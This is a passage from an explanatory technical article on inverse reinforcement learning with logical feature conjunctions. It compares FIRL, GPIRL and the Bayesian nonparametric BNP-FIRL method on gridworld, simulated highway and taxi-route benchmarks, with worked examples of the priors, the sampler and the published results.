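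MMPBoost (S)'s error rate in predicting the lawful driver's actions is only 1.2 percentage points higher than FIRL's. The table has no error bars, so that difference alone would be weak evidence for FIRL. The difference in feature distance is much larger, at 0.088 for MMPBoost (S) and 0.025 for FIRL, and the videos of speeding in the wrong places are consistent with it.

### GPIRL and experts who make mistakes

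GPIRL allows for mistakes, which FIRL's constraints do not, but it gives up the explicit conjunctions.

GPIRL uses the maximum entropy model of behaviour, in which the probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking that action. An action whose total is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose total is higher by 5 is about 148 times as likely, so most of the expert's mistakes lose little reward. GPIRL models the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. The covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′ is essentially β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²), where β sets the overall scale and λₖ is the weight on feature k. If λₖ is close to zero, two states that differ only in feature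 k must have almost the same reward, so the method can ignore a distractor by giving it a weight near zero. GPIRL searches for the rewards and weights that best explain the demonstrations, with a penalty on complicated reward functions. It stores the rewards at a limited number of points in feature space and interpolates the rest, including those on a new map.

The search can stop at a local optimum, so Levine and colleagues restarted it from random points when they used the more flexible of their two covariance functions. The learned reward is also harder to interpret than FIRL's. The weights indicate which features matter, but not how they combine. If both "near police" and "fast" have large weights, a reader still has to compute the reward for each combination to find out whether the driver likes or dislikes speeding near police.

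### Objectworld

Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects described earlier, comes from the 2011 experiments. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward follows the pattern given earlier and depends only on the distances to outer colours 1 and 2, so the inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

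On a 32 by 32 grid with two possible colours, the four distances (one for each inner and each outer colour) again give 128 yes/no indicators. With 12 colours, there are 768. In both cases, the true reward depends on only two indicators.

The researchers drew each demonstration, a path of length 8, from the maximum entropy model, so the expert's choices were partly random. One series of tests used two colours and varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 128. The other used 32 demonstrations and varied the number of colours from 2 to 12. The researchers repeated each test on eight random maps and also measured the expected value difference on transfer environments, where they placed the objects in new positions. The paper reports four transfer environments for each test, but a short summary by Levine and colleagues reports ten.

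The comparison included FIRL and the linear maximum entropy method, MaxEnt, which uses the same model of mistakes as GPIRL. A variant called MaxEnt/Lp also favoured rewards in which few features have large weights. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's rewards produced behaviour as good as that produced by the true reward, and its performance remained good as the number of colours grew. FIRL and MaxEnt improved with more paths, but GPIRL consistently outperformed both.

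According to Levine and colleagues, MaxEnt fell behind because a linear reward could not represent the interaction between the two colours, while FIRL was probably hurt by the mistakes in the demonstrations. FIRL still did better than the remaining methods in the study, which included MMP, MMPBoost and Abbeel and Ng's. Like FIRL, most of these methods do not model an expert who makes mistakes, and FIRL was the strongest of the methods without such a model.

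GPIRL's model of the expert was exactly the one that generated the data, which gave it an advantage. MaxEnt had the same advantage and still lost, so being able to represent a nonlinear reward must have mattered too. The scoring did not add to the advantage of having a matching model. The researchers computed a deterministic optimal policy for each learned reward, because judging FIRL by a partly random policy would have penalised it for not knowing the noise model. They also acknowledged choosing tasks that are hard for linear methods, and said they would expect MaxEnt to do about as well as GPIRL given good linear features.

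Half of the tests used the distances themselves instead of yes/no indicators. FIRL requires discrete features, so the researchers left it out of these tests. GPIRL was about as accurate as before, while MaxEnt got worse. Conjunctions can express any reward that depends only on yes/no indicators, but a reward that varies smoothly with distance needs many thresholds. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) later described the conjunction methods as covering only "a limited set of nonlinear rewards", which is too harsh for yes/no indicators.

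### Two different actions in one state

Because FIRL's constraints treat every recorded action as optimal, mistakes can contradict each other even within a single state. Suppose ten demonstrations pass through the same junction, and the expert turns left in nine of them and right in one. Let Q(left) and Q(right) be the expected totals after each turn, and let ε be the margin from the quadratic program. The demonstrations then require both of these:

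- Q(left) ≥ Q(right) + ε
- Q(right) ≥ Q(left) + ε

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is false for any positive margin, so no reward satisfies both. Without the margin, both hold only if Q(left) = Q(right), which means the expert doesn't care which way it turns. The result would be the same if the expert had turned left 999 times and right once, because the constraints depend on whether an action occurred, not how often.

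The maximum entropy model does use the frequencies. If we consider only these two actions, the model best fits nine left turns out of ten when Q(left) exceeds Q(right) by ln 9, or about 2.2. The single right turn counts as an occasional mistake and somewhat weakens the estimated preference for left.

FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so different actions demonstrated in the same state should be equally good. But the 2011 tests almost certainly contained many contradictions between actions that were not equally good. The tests with the most demonstrations used 128 paths of length 8, which gave about 1,000 recorded actions on a grid of 1,024 cells. Even if these had been spread at random, about a quarter of the cells would have come up at least twice, and the expert's preference for certain areas makes repeats more common. FIRL returned a reward in these tests, so the implementation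 must have had some way to resolve or tolerate the contradictions.

Treating the actions as tied would discard the nine-to-one preference. Keeping the more frequent action would work well at this junction, but it wouldn't help with a state that appears only once, where no other example would reveal a mistake. Such states are more common than repeated ones when there are only a few short paths on a large grid.

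Suppose the expert is in a cell near both relevant colours, where the true reward is +1, and carelessly steps out to a neighbouring cell worth 0. Nothing contradicts this action, so FIRL treats it as optimal and looks for a reward that makes leaving better than staying. The correct conjunction gives every cell near both colours the same reward, so the agent would stay. The stopping rule therefore rejects this conjunction and splits the group of cells again. One of the 128 indicators, such as "within 7 of inner colour 2", probably separates this cell from the others. Adding that condition reproduces the mistake on the training map, but on a new map it changes the reward of other cells for no reason.

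Mistakes like this can be frequent. If one of the five actions is better than each of the others by 3, an expert following the maximum entropy model chooses it only about 83% of the time. In 256 recorded actions, that is more than 40 mistakes, each of which FIRL would try to fit.

An example of the learned rewards in the 2011 paper fits this explanation. Levine and colleagues describe FIRL's reward as overly complex and say the imperfect expert would have been optimal under it. FIRL's results still improved with more paths, so the additional information must have outweighed the additional mistakes.

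Besides noise, the overestimated values discussed earlier may also contribute, because short paths have many endings and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction puts many unvisited cells within reach. Running FIRL on error-free paths over the same maps, with the same path lengths and random movement, could separate these causes.

The same weakness affects other methods that assume an optimal expert. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, MMP performs worse when the expert is suboptimal, because no reward makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's method also assumes demonstrations from an optimal policy, according to slides from Brown University (2024).

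### The highway with noisy and human drivers

The 2011 highway has three lanes, and the other vehicles all move at the same constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. Each other vehicle is either a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The features give the agent's speed, its lane, and the distance to the nearest vehicle of each type ahead and behind, measured separately for different lanes.

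In the main task, the driver goes as fast as possible but avoids driving at more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. This driver resembles the outlaw driver in the 2010 tests. The second task restricts speed in the rightmost lane instead, and its driver resembles the lawful driver. Levine and colleagues report similar results for this task.

For the police task, the researchers first generated between 2 and 64 demonstrations of 32 steps each, again with partly random choices. With yes/no indicators, GPIRL did only modestly better than FIRL and MaxEnt on the training highways, but much better on new ones. They concluded that the older methods had learned reasonable rewards but expressed them in the wrong features.

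This is a more serious problem for FIRL than for MaxEnt, because FIRL can express the combination of speed and police, and its constructed features were supposed to transfer. One would expect this outcome if FIRL had added irrelevant conditions to explain mistakes, since those conditions do little harm on the map that produced them.

Randomly generated mistakes may not resemble human ones, so Levine and colleagues also collected between 2 and 16 demonstrations from a person driving in the simulator. Because they had specified the task, they knew the true reward and could still calculate the expected value difference. They compared each learned policy with a partly random policy based on the true reward, not with the best possible one. A score of 0 therefore means that the learned policy did as well as a driver who has the right goal but makes mistakes.

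GPIRL again learned the most accurate reward, and it did about as well with human demonstrations as with generated ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the maximum entropy model describes human error reasonably well. The result is encouraging, but driving in a simple simulator with a stated goal leaves out some kinds of human error, such as misjudging the situation or changing one's mind about what one wants. Levine and colleagues list GPIRL, MaxEnt/Lp and FIRL as the three best methods on this task, so MaxEnt/Lp ranked alongside FIRL even though it is linear and could not represent the true reward.

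The researchers also mapped the reward for driving at top speed on each part of the road. GPIRL's map shows a penalty near police vehicles, as the true reward does, but the maps from FIRL and MaxEnt/Lp don't capture it accurately. This penalty depends on a single conjunction, driving at top speed and being near police, which is the kind of feature FIRL was designed to find. In 2013, Choi and Kim ran FIRL again on objectworld and a simulated highway, comparing it with a method that treats the conjunctions themselves as uncertain.

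## 2013: A Bayesian prior over conjunctions

FIRL returns a single tree, and a tie between two tests or one careless action in the demonstrations can change which one. BNP-FIRL, which Choi and Kim published in 2013, instead assigns a probability to every possible set of conjunctions and weights. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes what rewards are plausible before seeing the demonstrations. The demonstrations then shift probability towards rewards that explain the expert's actions, producing the posterior distribution.

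BNP stands for "Bayesian nonparametric", which here means that the method infers the number of conjunctions as well as their contents. A year earlier, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) had used the same general idea to infer the number of reward functions behind a mixed set of demonstrations.

### How likely the demonstrations are under a given reward

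BNP-FIRL extends the method proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so that method keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one.

To update that distribution, one needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrations D under a given reward r:

P(D | r, η) = ∏ exp(η Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(η Q\*(s, a′))

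The product runs over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a and then acting optimally. η measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. At η = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as η grows, mistakes become rarer. GPIRL also models the expert with a softmax of this form, but its action values account for possible later mistakes.

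Multiplying the probabilities of separate actions assumes that the expert always chooses in the same way. Doubling every reward also has the same effect in the formula as doubling η, so η cannot be separated from the size of the rewards. BNP-FIRL therefore takes η as given.

We can compute this for the earlier driver on two roads. On each road, the Q\* values of driving fast and driving slow differ by 0.9 times the difference in their rewards. With the true rewards and η = 1, the driver chooses fast on the empty road with probability 0.71 and slow on the policed road with probability 0.86. Suppose the demonstrations contain ten choices on each road, and the driver makes the better choice every time. Their likelihood is 0.71¹⁰ × 0.86¹⁰, or about 0.007.

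A weighted sum of the two plain indicators can do no better than a probability of 0.5 for every choice, because any weight on speed that improves the predictions on one road worsens them by more on the other. The likelihood is then 0.5²⁰, about 7,500 times smaller. With only one choice on each road, the ratio would be 2.4, and the prior could easily outweigh it.

If one of the ten choices on the empty road had been a mistake, the likelihood under the true reward would fall to 41% of its former value. The same mistake could leave FIRL's constraints with no solution.

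### Writing conjunctions as matrices

To place a probability distribution over conjunctions, Choi and Kim encode them as tables of zeros and ones. With M component features and K conjunctions, the encoding has four parts:

- Z has M rows and K columns. An entry of 1 in row m and column k lists component feature m as a member of conjunction k.
- U has the same shape. An entry of 1 means that the component feature appears in the conjunction as it is, and 0 means that it appears negated.
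- x has one entry for each component feature. If the entry is 0, that feature drops out of every conjunction, whatever Z contains.
- w has one weight for each conjunction.

Conjunction k is the logical AND of every component feature m for which both x and Z contain a 1, negated where U contains a 0. Evaluating all K conjunctions in every state gives the feature table Φ, and the reward is Φw, as in the linear methods. For the speeding driver, with an irrelevant indicator for school zones, one possible encoding is:

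| Component feature | x | First conjunction: Z, U | Second conjunction: Z, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Police near | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| School zone | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first column stands for "fast AND NOT police near" and the second for "fast AND police near". Weights of +1 and −2 give the true reward. Z includes the school-zone indicator in the first conjunction, but the indicator has no effect because its entry in x is 0. If that entry were 1, the first conjunction would be "fast AND NOT police near AND school zone".

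Many encodings describe the same reward. Entries of U matter only where x and Z are both 1, the order of the columns is arbitrary, and two identical columns with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 act like one column with a weight of 1. If x is 0 for every member of a conjunction, the conjunction only adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't affect the driver's choices.

### The Indian buffet process

The prior on Z has to cover tables with any number of columns, so Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process, a distribution over tables of zeros and ones with a fixed number of rows and no limit on columns. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe it as a line of customers at a restaurant with infinitely many dishes. Each customer takes some dishes that earlier customers chose, with popular dishes more likely, and then tries a few new ones.

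In BNP-FIRL the customers are component features and the dishes are conjunctions. The process has one parameter, α, and uses the Poisson distribution, which gives probabilities to the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, for a chosen average. The first component feature starts a Poisson number of conjunctions with average α. The m-th component feature then does two things:

1. It joins each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier component features in that conjunction.
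2. It starts a Poisson number of new conjunctions with average α/m.

Suppose that "fast" comes first and starts a conjunction. "Police near" comes second and joins it with probability 1/2. The third component feature then joins that conjunction with probability 2/3 if "police near" joined, or 1/3 if "fast" is still alone.

The expected number of conjunctions is the sum of the averages for new ones, α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M). The sum in brackets is the M-th harmonic number. For the 31 component features of the highway and α = 1, the expected number is 4.03. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) points out that a sum of independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count. With an average of 4.03, the number of conjunctions is between two and six about 80% of the time.

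The harmonic number grows slowly, so the expected number of conjunctions rises only from 5.4 with 128 component features to 7.2 with the 768 of the largest objectworld. A much longer list of component features therefore doesn't make the expected reward much more complicated, at least as measured by the number of conjunctions.

The prior tends to produce long conjunctions. If the order of the columns is ignored, the probability of a table doesn't depend on which component feature came first, so every feature belongs to α conjunctions on average, just as the first one does. With α = 1, the 31 highway indicators have an average of 31 memberships in total, spread over about four conjunctions, or nearly eight per conjunction. The true highway reward needs only short combinations of speed and distance.

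The distribution of conjunction lengths follows from a formula in Griffiths and Ghahramani's review. Any particular set of j component features forms a conjunction α(j − 1)!(M − j)!/M! times on average. There are M!/(j!(M − j)!) such sets, so the expected number of conjunctions with exactly j members is α/j. With α = 1, the expected number is 1 for conjunctions with one member, 1/2 for those with two, and 1/3 for those with three. The expected number with 16 or more members is 0.7. With random negations, a conjunction that long would usually contradict itself, for example by requiring a police car to be within 1 but not within 3.

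Ghahramani and colleagues had already proposed a version with a second parameter, which changes the number of columns without changing the average number of memberships in a row. Setting the second parameter to 5, with 31 component features and α = 1, gives about ten conjunctions with three members each. Choi and Kim kept the one-parameter version and added the vector x.

### Leaving component features out altogether

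The vector x comes from work on gene expression. In *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model*, Rai and Daumé (2009) wanted to find groups of genes that act together in data covering several thousand genes, most of them irrelevant. Under the ordinary buffet process, even an irrelevant gene is likely to join a group that many others have already joined. Rai and Daumé therefore let some customers, which here are genes, leave the restaurant without choosing anything.

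Conjunctions differ slightly from the gene model, where an irrelevant gene can join a group with a strength of zero without worsening the fit. Each condition added to a conjunction restricts the states where the conjunction is true. This changes the likelihood if the demonstrations cover the excluded states. Otherwise, the prior has to discourage irrelevant conditions.

In BNP-FIRL, each entry of x is 1 with probability κ. κ is also unknown and has a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, β₁ and β₂. The average of κ is β₁/(β₁ + β₂), so setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 9 means expecting a tenth of the component features to matter.

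Switching off rows also makes the conjunctions shorter. If x leaves five of the 31 highway indicators on, those five rows of Z follow a buffet process with five customers. For α = 1, the expected number of conjunctions with at least one active member falls from 4.03 to 2.3. The five indicators have an average of five memberships in total, or about two per conjunction, which suits a reward like the speeding driver's much better.

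The prior on U makes each entry 0 or 1 with equal probability, so negated and plain conditions are equally likely. The weights are independent under their prior, but Choi and Kim leave the shape of the weights' distribution open. For rewards in individual states, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a normal or Laplace distribution when most rewards are probably close to zero. A similar prior on the weights in BNP-FIRL would make large weights unlikely unless the demonstrations support them.

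Multiplying the likelihood by all these priors gives the posterior, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

P(x, Z, U, w | D) ∝ P(D | Φw, η) P(w) P(x) P(Z) P(U)

### One sweep of the sampler

Nobody can compute this posterior directly, because the constant requires a sum over every possible table, so Choi and Kim use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts from some encoding and repeatedly makes small random changes, following rules that make it spend more time in encodings with a higher posterior probability. In the long run, the encodings it visits form a sample from the posterior. The rules use only ratios of posterior probabilities, so the unknown constant cancels.

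A sweep goes through all the parts of the encoding in turn. It begins with x. For each component feature m, the sampler computes the likelihood with x set to 1 and with x set to 0, leaving everything else unchanged. Call these L₁ and L₀. If n of the other component features are switched on, the odds of choosing 1 over 0 are

(L₁ / L₀) × (β₁ + n) / (β₂ + M − 1 − n)

The sampler picks 1 or 0 at random with these odds. The second factor comes from averaging over κ in advance, so κ doesn't need a value. The published formula has M in place of M − 1, which makes little difference with dozens of component features. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and two of the other 30 highway indicators are on, the second factor is 3/29. A component feature is then on more often than off only if including it makes the demonstrations at least about ten times as likely.

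Next, the sampler updates each entry of U. Plain and negated conditions have equal prior probability, so the odds are just L₁/L₀.

The sampler then updates Z one row at a time. For a conjunction that has n members besides component feature m, the odds of including m are (L₁/L₀) × n/(M − n). After finishing row m, the sampler proposes a Poisson number of new conjunctions in which m is the only member, with mean α/M, and draws their negations and weights from the priors. The paper gives this mean as α/m in one sentence, but α/M fits the buffet process because any component feature can count as the last to arrive. The sampler always accepts a proposal that raises the likelihood, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old.

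The sampler updates the weights last. For each weight, it draws a proposed value from a normal distribution centred on the current one. It accepts or rejects the proposal in the same way, except that the ratio also includes the prior probabilities of the current and proposed weights.

The example of the driver on two roads shows how these steps can produce a conjunction of two conditions. Suppose there are 31 component features and 20 recorded choices, as before, and the sampler starts with no conjunctions. It proposes "fast" with a weight of +1. This improves the predictions for the empty road but worsens those for the policed road by more, so the likelihood falls to 14% of its previous value. The sampler still accepts the proposal about one time in seven.

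If it accepts, it can later add "NOT police near" to the new conjunction. Adding it removes the wrong predictions on the policed road and multiplies the likelihood by about 240. Only one other component feature belongs to the conjunction, so the prior odds are 1 to 30. The combined odds favour adding the condition by about 8 to 1, provided that x has "police near" switched on and U has it negated.

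BNP-FIRL sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so it can continue where FIRL's greedy tree had no useful first test. But this becomes harder with more data. With 100 choices on each road, the sampler would almost never accept "fast" with a weight of +1. It would have to propose a much smaller weight first, such as 0.1, which it would accept 82% of the time.

Larger changes could help. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe a sampler for film ratings that can also split one feature into two or merge two into one, which lets it move between quite different explanations in a single step. The published algorithm for BNP-FIRL has no such moves.

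The sampler also has no step for removing a conjunction. It updates an entry of Z only if the conjunction has another member, so the last member can never be removed, and its proposals only add columns. If this description is taken literally, the number of conjunctions could never fall, and the sampler would not draw from the posterior. Griffiths and Ghahramani's basic sampler deletes a column when the row being updated is its only member. They call this a heuristic when data are involved, because the order of the updates then depends on the current table, which breaks an assumption behind the method.

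Rai and Daumé's acceptance rule suggests a sounder fix, since it compares the current set of new columns with a proposed set. In BNP-FIRL, a proposal would replace all the conjunctions in which m is the only member, possibly with none. Choi and Kim report small sets of conjunctions, so their program probably removed columns in a similar way.

### What a sweep costs

Every update compares the current encoding, whose likelihood the sampler has already computed, with one alternative. Evaluating the alternative means computing Q\* for a new reward, which may require solving the whole decision process again. With 128 component features and four conjunctions, a sweep has up to 1,284 such evaluations. By comparison, a round of FIRL with a 20-leaf tree requires solving 39 planning problems.

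Many of these updates leave the reward unchanged, however, and an implementation can skip the evaluation. Suppose x has eight component features switched on, and each belongs to exactly one of the four conjunctions:

| Update | Evaluations without skipping | Evaluations that can change the choices |
|---|---|---|
| x | 128 | At most 128 |
| U | 512 | 8 |
| Z, existing conjunctions | 512 | 32 |
| Z, new conjunctions | 128 | Almost none |
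| Weights | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1,284 | About 172 at most |

An entry of U has an effect only if its component feature is switched on and belongs to the conjunction, which leaves eight entries. Changing Z has an effect only in rows that are switched on in x, which leaves eight rows of four entries. When updating x, the sampler can skip any component feature that belongs to no conjunction in Z.

With α = 1, the average number of new conjunctions in a proposal is 1/128, so nearly all proposals are empty. A non-empty proposal still adds only a constant to the reward if its component feature is switched off. Other updates have no effect because indicators overlap. For example, adding "within 3 of a police car" to a conjunction that already requires "within 2" doesn't change its value in any state. The sampler can detect this by comparing the old and new columns of Φ, which takes much less computation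 than planning.

The remaining evaluations don't always need a full solution. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps the optimal policy for the current reward. For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the rewards, so they are easy to update. PolicyWalk updates them for the proposed reward and checks whether any other action has become better. If none has, the old policy is still optimal and the values are correct. Otherwise, a few rounds of policy improvement starting from the old policy are usually enough.

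Reusing the old policy works especially well for the weights in BNP-FIRL. For a fixed policy π, the value of an action is Σₖ wₖ μₖ(s, a), where μₖ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of conjunction k after taking action a in state s and then following π, so changing one weight changes only one term. But flipping an entry of U can turn "fast AND police near" into "fast AND NOT police near", which changes the reward in many states at once. The old policy is then a poorer starting point than it is in PolicyWalk, which changes the reward in small steps.

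Later work has further reduced this computation for rewards without conjunctions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that draws action values and calculates the reward from them, which takes much less computation at each step. It scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states. The simpler steps also make gradients easy to compute, so the sampler can use them to choose its moves. BNP-FIRL could not use this method unchanged, because its tables contain only zeros and ones and so have no gradients, and because freely chosen action values would usually imply a reward that a few conjunctions cannot express.

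The total computation depends on the number of sweeps as well as the computation in each one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk gets close to the posterior after a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Their proof assumes a uniform prior over bounded rewards, with a separate reward for each state, so it doesn't cover a sampler that moves between sets of conjunctions. If BNP-FIRL needed 1,000 sweeps, it could require up to 172,000 evaluations even with skipping.

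### One reward to act on and another to show

The sampler produces many encodings. Choi and Kim summarize them in one way to get a single policy for an agent, and in another way to get a single set of formulas for a person who wants to understand the expert.

They estimate the reward by averaging the sampled rewards in each state. This posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, and Ramachandran and Amir show that it is also the right reward for choosing a policy. A fixed policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The optimal policy for the average reward therefore has the highest expected value, and so the smallest expected loss compared with knowing the true reward.

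Suppose 60% of the sampled rewards give +1 for driving fast past a school, 40% give −4, and slow driving always gets 0. The average for fast driving is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so a policy that maximizes the average reward slows down. An agent that used only the most common reward would drive fast and lose 1 per step on average. Ramachandran and Amir similarly consider the single most probable reward less representative than the mean when the posterior has several separate peaks.

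The conjunctions cannot be averaged this way. One sample may have three conjunctions and another five, so their tables Φ have different numbers of columns. Even when the numbers match, the first column might stand for "fast AND police near" in one sample and "school zone" in another. Averaging these columns would give 0.5 in some states, but an AND of yes/no conditions can only be 0 or 1. Choi and Kim therefore show the formulas and weights from the sample with the highest posterior probability.

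As a result, the published formulas do not exactly describe the reward behind the policy. The best single sample could reward driving fast past a school, even though the policy slows down there. The mean also has no compact formula to carry over to a new map, but one can still transfer it by evaluating each sample's conjunctions on that map and averaging the resulting rewards.

### Overlapping conjunctions and tree leaves

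BNP-FIRL allows several conjunctions to be true at once and adds their weights, so it can avoid the large trees that FIRL's separate leaves sometimes require. It can do this even for some rewards that are not sums of single indicators.

Take six independent indicators, a to f, and a reward made up of three bonuses: 1 if a and b are both true, 2 if c and d are both true, and 4 if e and f are both true. Each combination of bonuses has a different total, from 0 to 7. BNP-FIRL can write this reward with three conjunctions:

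r = 1 × (a AND b) + 2 × (c AND d) + 4 × (e AND f)

A tree needs at least 27 leaves to reproduce it exactly. To see why, consider only the situations in which at least one indicator in each pair is true. Each pair then has three possibilities (both true, only the first, or only the second), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such situations. No two of them can share a leaf:

- If one situation has both a and b true and another has only a, a leaf containing both cannot test b. That leaf would mix cases with and without the first bonus.
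- If one situation has only a true and another has only b, a leaf containing both can test neither indicator. It would also contain cases where both are true, and so would again mix cases with and without the bonus.

The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. A tree with exactly 27 leaves exists. It tests a, then tests b only if a is true, which produces three leaves, and repeats this pattern for the second and third pairs within every branch.

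Overlapping conjunctions never need more features than a tree does, because a tree with L leaves is a weighted sum of L conjunctions. FIRL's stopping rule may let it use fewer than 27 leaves in practice, but the resulting reward would be an approximation that fits the demonstrations and may not fit another map.

Overlap also affects predictions about situations that the expert never encountered. Suppose the demonstrations include each bonus separately but never all three together. The three weights sum to 7 for the missing combination. In the 27-leaf tree, that combination has its own leaf, and the demonstrations provide little information about its reward. Adding the bonuses is a guess, and it would be wrong if the expert lost interest after collecting two of them. BNP-FIRL can also represent that case, using a fourth conjunction of all six indicators with a negative weight, but only demonstrations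 of the combination would provide evidence for it.

Choi and Kim say BNP-FIRL outperformed FIRL on objectworld mainly because of this difference. Their explanation is incomplete, since a tree can express the true objectworld reward with three leaves, just as it can for the speeding driver. If FIRL used many more leaves, its search must have failed to find the small tree.

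## 2013: Results on objectworld, the highway and taxi routes

Choi and Kim tested BNP-FIRL on the objectworld and highway simulators from 2011 and on GPS records of taxi trips in San Francisco. In the simulators they compared it with FIRL and GPIRL, using the code Levine and colleagues had released with their paper. Choi and Kim published the simulator results as graphs of the expected value difference, without exact numbers.

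### Objectworld with and without mistakes

The objectworld tests used ten random training maps of 32 by 32 cells, with ten transfer environments for each. Each demonstration was a path of 20 steps, compared with 8 in 2011, and each object had one colour instead of an inner and an outer one. One series of tests varied the number of demonstrations while using four colours, which gives 128 component features, and the other varied the number of colours while using 50 demonstrations.

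With demonstrations from an optimal policy, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and about as well as GPIRL. In 2011, Levine and colleagues had thought that mistakes in the demonstrations were the likely reason for FIRL's poor scores on objectworld. Mistakes may well have made those scores worse, but they cannot explain why FIRL fell behind here, because these demonstrations contained none. FIRL may have fallen behind because it chooses tests greedily or because its quadratic program tends to set values too high where a path ends.

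Choi and Kim report the number of features for only one example, in which BNP-FIRL built 4 and FIRL built 21. The true reward needs only two conjunctions, or three leaves in a tree, so FIRL's tree had seven times as many leaves as necessary. The extra leaves must come from tests on distractors or on the right colours at the wrong distances.

In a second set of tests, the expert took a random action 20% of the time. Fifty demonstrations contain 1,000 actions, so about 200 were random. If the expert picked these evenly from the five available actions, one of which was best, about 160 were mistakes. BNP-FIRL now did better than both FIRL and GPIRL.

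BNP-FIRL's lead over FIRL is unsurprising, since FIRL treats every recorded action as optimal. Its lead over GPIRL is harder to explain. Choi and Kim suggest that BNP-FIRL's likelihood is particularly robust to noisy behaviour, but both methods use a softmax of action values. Neither likelihood fits this expert, whose random actions are chosen regardless of their value, whereas the mistakes generated in 2011 fitted GPIRL's model exactly.

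The difference could also come from the prior. A reward made of a few conjunctions gives the same value to many cells, so BNP-FIRL cannot easily change the reward in one cell to fit one mistake. GPIRL's more flexible function may be able to do so. Running GPIRL's reward model with BNP-FIRL's likelihood would help separate the two explanations. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) later proposed a broader framework that also models how far the expert is from optimal.

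### The simulated highway

The highway test used ten random highways, the 31 component features listed earlier, and the driver who avoids high speeds near police. An optimal policy ran for 200 time steps to produce the demonstrations, and attempts to change lane or speed failed 30% of the time.

BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL, but slightly worse than GPIRL. In Choi and Kim's maps of the learned rewards at each speed, those from BNP-FIRL and GPIRL look very similar to the true reward, while FIRL's looks very different. FIRL had also missed the police penalty in 2011, but then it was learning from a human driver who made mistakes, whereas the driver here was optimal.

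Two rewards can look almost the same on such a map and still lead to different driving. Suppose that under the true reward, speeding past a police car brings a total penalty of 6 and slowing down forfeits 5 in reward for speed, so the best policy is to slow down. If the learned penalty is 4.5, the patch around the police car is only slightly paler on the map, but the learned policy speeds past and earns 1 less true reward than the best policy each time. An error of this kind could account for BNP-FIRL's small deficit.

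### Predicting taxi routes

To test on real behaviour, Choi and Kim selected 500 trips by ten taxis from a dataset of 500 taxis. The trips total 1,137 miles and average 2.27 miles each. A preprocessing algorithm matched the GPS points to a road network of 20,531 segments. Each segment is a state, and each action is a choice of road at an intersection.

The 18 component features, counting each category separately, describe the road (its type, speed limit, number of lanes, and whether it is one-way) and the angle of the turn. They depend on actions as well as states because the driver chooses whether to make a hard left turn.

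Each trip has its own destination, and therefore its own decision process. Choi and Kim assumed that the drivers' preferences about roads and turns are the same on every trip. They also required every weight to be negative and set the reward at the destination to zero. Driving can therefore only lower the total reward, and the best route to the destination is the one that lowers it least.

The taxi test did not include FIRL or GPIRL because adapting them to many decision processes that share the same features and weights was not straightforward. BNP-FIRL needs only a small change, which is to calculate each trip's probability from the action values for its destination and then multiply the probabilities together. FIRL's quadratic program has an unknown value for every state, and the value of a road segment depends on where the driver is going, so 400 training trips to different destinations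 would give the program about 8 million unknown values instead of 20,531. GPIRL looks easier to extend, since its likelihood is also a product over paths. Without these two methods, BNP-FIRL had no nonlinear competitor in the test.

It was compared with four simpler methods. The first always takes the shortest path. The second, a heuristic, counts how often the taxis used each feature and assigns larger penalties to the rarer ones. The other two, MaxEntIRL and MAP-BIRL, are linear methods that learn one weight for each component feature. MAP-BIRL searches for the most probable reward in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model.

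Choi and Kim used five-fold cross-validation, which means learning from four fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. They published these averages and standard errors:

| Method | Route distance predicted correctly (%) | Turns predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 48.70 (±0.70) | 86.28 (±0.18) |
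| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 48.42 (±0.54) | 86.22 (±0.24) |
| MAP-BIRL | 46.87 (±0.92) | 84.97 (±0.58) |
| Heuristic weights | 43.42 (±0.23) | 83.79 (±0.21) |
| MaxEntIRL | 42.80 (±1.07) | 80.27 (±0.67) |
| Shortest path | 32.91 (±0.21) | 77.06 (±0.14) |

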